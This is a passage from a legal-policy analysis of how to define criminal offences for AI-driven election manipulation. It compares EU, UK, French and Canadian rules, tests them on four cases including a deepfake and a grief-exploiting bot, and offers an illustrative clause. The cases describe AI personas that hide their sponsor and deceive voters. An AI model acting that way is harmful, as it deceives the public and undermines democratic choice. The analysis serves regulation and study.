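The drafter also has to say what the operator must have hidden. Boine lists four things that people may not know:

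- the goal of the system or of whoever is using it
- that an AI system may be trying to influence them
- the techniques it can use
- the information the company has about them.

A rule that covered all four would make nearly every modern campaign illegal, because parties don't publish their message tests or voter files. The goal is the best one to cover, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost influence when people saw its instructions but not when they saw only an AI label.

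A definition must also settle whether staying silent about who is behind a message counts as hiding it. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for an international forum on information and democracy, mentions that opposition activists in Belarus created an artificial "candidate" to spread their ideas without exposing real people to repression. A law against undisclosed sponsors would make these activists criminals, but a law against false claims about the speaker would not, as long as they admitted that the candidate was artificial. That is a strong reason to prohibit only false claims, although the law would then not cover an anonymous account that makes no claim about who runs it.

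### Intention and result

The maker of the Connolly video presumably meant to mislead people, since the video included a fake news report. Proving that the maker meant to help a particular candidate would be much harder. The line about Humphreys might have come from one of her supporters or from a prankster who wanted the story to sound complete. An offence should therefore require an intention to affect how or whether people vote, regardless of whom the operator wanted to win. This definition would still exclude an agency like LKM if it cared only about its fee, unless the law treats knowledge of the client's aim as enough.

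If the offence required a changed election result, the maker of the video would escape liability, because Connolly won. If it required changed votes, it would be very hard to prove. A test of likely effect avoids both problems, but people can disagree about what is likely. The Irish Examiner called the video "obviously fake but also believable-looking", and a defence lawyer would cite the words "obviously fake" to argue that it was unlikely to affect voters.

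An offence with no result element is the clearest, but it covers lies that could never have mattered, such as a false age on a profile. A drafter can exclude these by borrowing the British materiality requirement and covering only false claims that would make a reasonable reader take the message more seriously.

### How much harm to require

The European Commission considered a much lower harm threshold than the one in the final AI Act. According to Boine, a draft that leaked in April 2021 would have banned systems that manipulate people through the design of choices or interfaces, causing them to act, form an opinion or decide "to their detriment". The official proposal a few weeks later did not include this ban. Boine thinks the Commission probably wanted to protect nudging, which steers people's choices without removing any options.

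"Detriment" would have covered more political influence than "significant harm" does, but a judge could not have applied it to a changed vote without deciding which party the voter should have supported.

*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) instead widens the meaning of harm to include harm to a person's time and to the right to an "un-manipulated opinion". This would bring many influence operations within the ban. But if a manipulated opinion is itself a harm, every successful manipulation meets the harm requirement, so the requirement hardly narrows the ban.

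Şimşek separates process harm, which comes from improper means of influence, from outcome harm, such as false beliefs or financial loss. A drafter who mainly objects to the means should drop the harm requirement and define those means tightly. The law can then cover synthetic personas even if they upset nobody. But this definition doesn't distinguish serious cases from trivial ones, so the drafter has to do that through the mental element, a minimum scale or the penalty.

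### Foreign states and minimum scale

Requiring a foreign link keeps a serious offence out of domestic politics, but it makes the case depend on a fact that investigators may never establish. Vijay Rangarajan, who runs the UK's Electoral Commission, told a panel in October 2026 that finding the people behind a deepfake usually takes weeks or months, if it is possible at all. Ball reports that the Commission is therefore building a "perpetrator neutral" system meant to warn candidates about a deepfake within three hours.

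A prosecutor needs a specific person to charge, and may identify a campaign's operator without knowing who the client was. A drafter can allow for this by making the foreign link a reason for a longer sentence instead of an element of the offence. The offence then applies to domestic parties too, so the rest of the definition has to be narrow.

Setting a minimum scale avoids criminalising a teenager with two fake accounts. Spending is a poor measure of scale because AI has made campaigns cheap. Şimşek describes CounterCloud, an experimental system that found articles, wrote rebuttals, attributed them to invented journalists and simulated readers' comments for $400 a month. View counts are also a poor measure for a criminal offence, because nobody can know in advance how far a post will spread. Large numbers of accounts or views don't prove a political purpose either. Researchers at AI Forensics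 found 354 automated TikTok accounts with about 4.5 billion views in total, but much activity of this kind is commercial.

The number of false identities is a better measure, because operators know how many they run. Any fixed minimum is somewhat arbitrary, though, and an operator who knows that the minimum is ten may run nine. A minimum that makes sense for false identities is also a poor fit for deepfakes of candidates, because a single video can do more damage than a thousand weak accounts.

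### Exceptions

Şimşek concludes that a general offence of using unlabelled synthetic personas would be difficult to justify, because it would interfere with satire, fiction and art. Şimşek discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that states should punish people who make "counterfeit people" the way they punish counterfeiters of money, because both damage the trust that everyone relies on. But forged banknotes have almost no legitimate use, whereas novelists and comedians invent people all the time.

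Şimşek's narrower alternative is to consider criminal law only where someone intends to defraud, manipulate public opinion, interfere with democratic processes or exploit vulnerable people. This protects most artists, but "manipulate public opinion" still contains the word the drafter was trying to avoid.

Exceptions work better when they protect an activity than when they protect a profession. If the law exempted news organisations, LKM could use its 70 news websites to claim the exemption. If the law exempts only deception that is necessary for an investigation in the public interest, it protects an undercover reporter but not LKM. It can similarly protect researchers if an ethics board has approved their study. People who campaign openly don't need an exception if the law covers only campaigns that make a false claim about who is speaking.

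People have to apply these exceptions case by case. During the local elections of May 2026, the UK's Electoral Commission tested software that analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these misleading enough to refer to the platforms or the police, so the software could narrow the search but could not reliably identify which posts mattered.

### Two scholarly proposals

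Franklin, Tomei and Gorman wrote their definitions for the European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act. They accept Bermúdez and colleagues' broad definition of a subliminal technique and add tests for the other terms. They call a technique purposefully manipulative if the system has an incentive to influence someone, acts with intent, and does so covertly.

One definition of intent is based on behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether software has a mind. Under this definition, an AI system intends an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise when the outcome happens, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits from it. This would help with the consultant's agents, which repeated the story about unpaid fines because people shared it. It also distinguishes systematic deception from random mistakes.

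Their test for incentives fits influence operations less well. Under the test, a system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if that behaviour earned it a reward during training. This suits a recommendation system trained to keep people watching. But LKM used a general-purpose model, and the reason to slant its articles came from the agency's instructions. A court that applied the test literally might find no incentive.

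They define deception as an intentional act by a system to create a false impression about "its goals, capabilities, operations, or effects". The act must also be intended to distort somebody's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Connolly video gave a false impression of a candidate, not of an AI system, so it might fall outside this definition. By including harm, the definition also repeats a condition already in the article.

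Their fullest definition is of an informed decision, which requires full comprehension of the options and consequences, accurate and sufficient information, awareness of how far AI is influencing the choice, and the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. In an election, hardly any voter meets the first requirement. The last requirement is also circular, because proof of a manipulative technique would automatically prove that the decision was uninformed, and a separate test of impairment would add nothing.

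They also want the Act to protect preferences as well as behaviour, since a system could change what people like long before they act on it. This would cover a campaign that only made people more cynical. It would also cover every advertisement that makes a product or a politician more likeable, so the definition would rely almost entirely on its other conditions to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

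Boine's *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (*Emory International Law Review*, 2025) starts from dignity and defines manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". Boine's thesis illustrates this with two campaigns that target women when they feel most insecure. A company that sells them beauty products uses them for profit, while a public campaign that encourages them to accept their bodies treats their well-being as the goal.

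In legal form, Boine's ban would apply to AI systems that:

- use "techniques or information beyond a person's knowledge"
- are likely to cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made
- thereby serve the interests of one of the system's operators.

The proposal avoids the word "manipulation" because scholars disagree about what it means. It also drops the harm requirement, partly because manipulation already violates dignity and partly because the damage often can't be measured. Judges know the second condition from consumer law. Boine argues that they can also establish what a person knew more easily than whether the person consciously perceived something.

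Boine's proposal solves the AI Act's main problem with political operations, since an authority would no longer need to find a voter who had suffered, but it covers too much. Suppose a candidate uses AI to test 50 slogans and prints the one that wins the most votes on a poster. Voters don't know about the test, some may vote differently because of the slogan, and the candidate benefits, so the candidate has broken the rule even though the poster is honest. In commerce, the operator's interest helps separate a seller from a public health campaign, but it can't separate manipulative candidates from honest ones, because every candidate has an interest in winning.

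### Four cases under four laws

The Connolly video and three invented cases show what each element does in practice:

- Foreign personas: a foreign government runs 500 synthetic personas that pose as local voters and share only true arguments against a candidate.
- Labelled chatbot: a domestic party's chatbot says whose it is and that it is AI, then tells voters in frightening detail what crime will be like if the other side wins.
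- Connolly deepfake: the 2025 video, whose maker is unknown.
- Grief bot: a domestic campaign group's bot uses death notices to find bereaved people. It calls itself an independent AI companion, hides how it chose them, and blames the government for their relatives' deaths so that they will vote against it.

The table treats each law as if it applied in the country concerned. The last column uses a rule like Canada's ban on knowingly false statements about voting and candidates.

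| Case | EU ban | UK foreign interference | French subjection | False statements about voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign personas | Probably no: no significant harm | Probably yes: false identities for a foreign power | No: no subjection | No: the arguments are true |
| Labelled chatbot | Probably no: no significant harm | No: no foreign power | No: no subjection | No: nothing false about voting |
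| Connolly deepfake | Probably no: losing a vote isn't significant harm | Unproven: no known foreign link | No: no subjection | Yes, if the maker is found: a knowing lie about who is standing |
| Grief bot | Possibly: serious psychological harm may be likely | No: no foreign power | Probably no: subjection and serious harm are hard to prove | No: nothing false about voting |

The outcome under British law for the foreign personas is uncertain because the Act doesn't define "interfering". If investigators could connect the Connolly video to a foreign state, interference would be easier to establish, because the video told people not to vote at all.

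The grief bot is the most borderline case under EU law. Bereavement isn't on the AI Act's list of protected vulnerabilities, so an authority would probably have to use the general ban and show that weeks of such conversations were likely to cause serious psychological harm. European consumer law is more flexible. Boine quotes Commission guidance that calls vulnerability "dynamic and situational" and gives the example of a trader who targets a teenager upset by events at home. It might therefore be easier to bring a case against a shop that preyed on grief than against a political group that did the same.

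Franklin, Tomei and Gorman would extend the list to psychological traits, but they define these as "relatively stable" characteristics, and grief is temporary. Boine's rule would cover the grief bot and the foreign personas. It would also cover the Connolly video if an authority could show that its maker had an interest in the result, but that is hard to show when the maker is unknown. It might even cover the labelled chatbot, because voters wouldn't know which techniques it was using on them.

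### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, not the text of any law or bill. It prohibits false claims about who is speaking and doesn't use the word "manipulation".

> **Illustrative clause: deceptive AI campaigning**
>
> 1. A person commits an offence if they use an AI system to send messages to the public or selected members of it, intending to affect how or whether people vote, and the messages falsely present:
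>    (a) an AI-run identity as a real person;
>    (b) an AI-run identity as independent of the campaign it serves; or
>    (c) AI-made images or sound as something a real person said or did.
> 2. The person must know that the presentation is false, or realise that it may be false and unreasonably take that risk.
> 3. The false presentation must be likely to make a reasonable member of the audience take the messages more seriously.
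> 4. For (a) and (b), the person must run at least ten such identities or use them in conversations with at least ten people.
> 5. The prosecutor need not prove that anyone believed the messages, voted differently or suffered harm.
> 6. There is no offence if a reasonable member of the audience would recognise satire, parody or fiction, or if the deception was necessary for journalism in the public interest or for research that an ethics board had approved. If there is evidence of an exception, the prosecutor must disprove it.
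> 7. A court may impose a longer sentence if the person acted for a foreign state or chose people because of a vulnerability such as bereavement.

The government staff behind the foreign personas knowingly presented software as local voters, so they would be guilty even though the personas' arguments were true. The clause wouldn't apply if the staff used the personas only to make people distrust their institutions, and not to influence a vote. A drafter could cover that case by replacing "how or whether people vote" with "public opinion", but the offence would then also cover much advertising and ordinary activism.

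The labelled chatbot is legal under the clause, even if it invents crime statistics. Some people will see this as a serious gap, although voters at least know which party is responsible. A legislature could add a separate rule against knowingly false statements of fact, but that rule would face the objections to policing political speech.

The maker of the Connolly video would be guilty, and telling supporters not to vote is good evidence of the required intention. People who shared the video because they thought it was real would be innocent. Somebody who knew it was fake and reposted it by hand might not be guilty either, because reposting by hand might not count as using an AI system. An actor who imitated Connolly's voice without AI would not be guilty, though voters would be just as deceived. A drafter could fix both problems by covering knowing distribution and removing the reference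 to AI, but this would make the offence much wider.

The operator of the grief bot would be guilty because the bot falsely called itself independent, and could receive a longer sentence for targeting bereaved people. But if the bot openly belonged to a party, the clause would allow it to target the same people and exploit their grief. A rule against targeting bereaved people would be easy to evade. Boine describes a complaint about text messages sent to Jewish voters, which Éric Zemmour, a French presidential candidate, answered by saying that his party's data broker had listed people interested in antisemitism, not Jewish people. An operator could similarly claim to have targeted people reading about inheritance tax.

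Operators could also rent accounts from real people and let AI write the posts. Each account's owner is real and may agree with every word, so a court might find no false claim. In the United States, the clause would also be hard to reconcile with *Alvarez* because it punishes lies without requiring any injury.

Even a perfect clause would do little to protect voters in the last week of a campaign. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's electoral commission, compared tackling election deepfakes to "whack-a-mole" (RTÉ, *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*). Usually only platforms can remove them in time, and their record in Ireland's 2025 presidential election was poor. Researchers could report election-related posts to the platforms for review (FuJo, *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted*, 2026). They flagged 85 posts as electoral disinformation, and the platforms acted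 on 13 (The Irish Times, *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election*, 2026). X had already withdrawn from commitments to tackle fake accounts and stop disinformation from earning money (Cunningham, *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation*, 2026).
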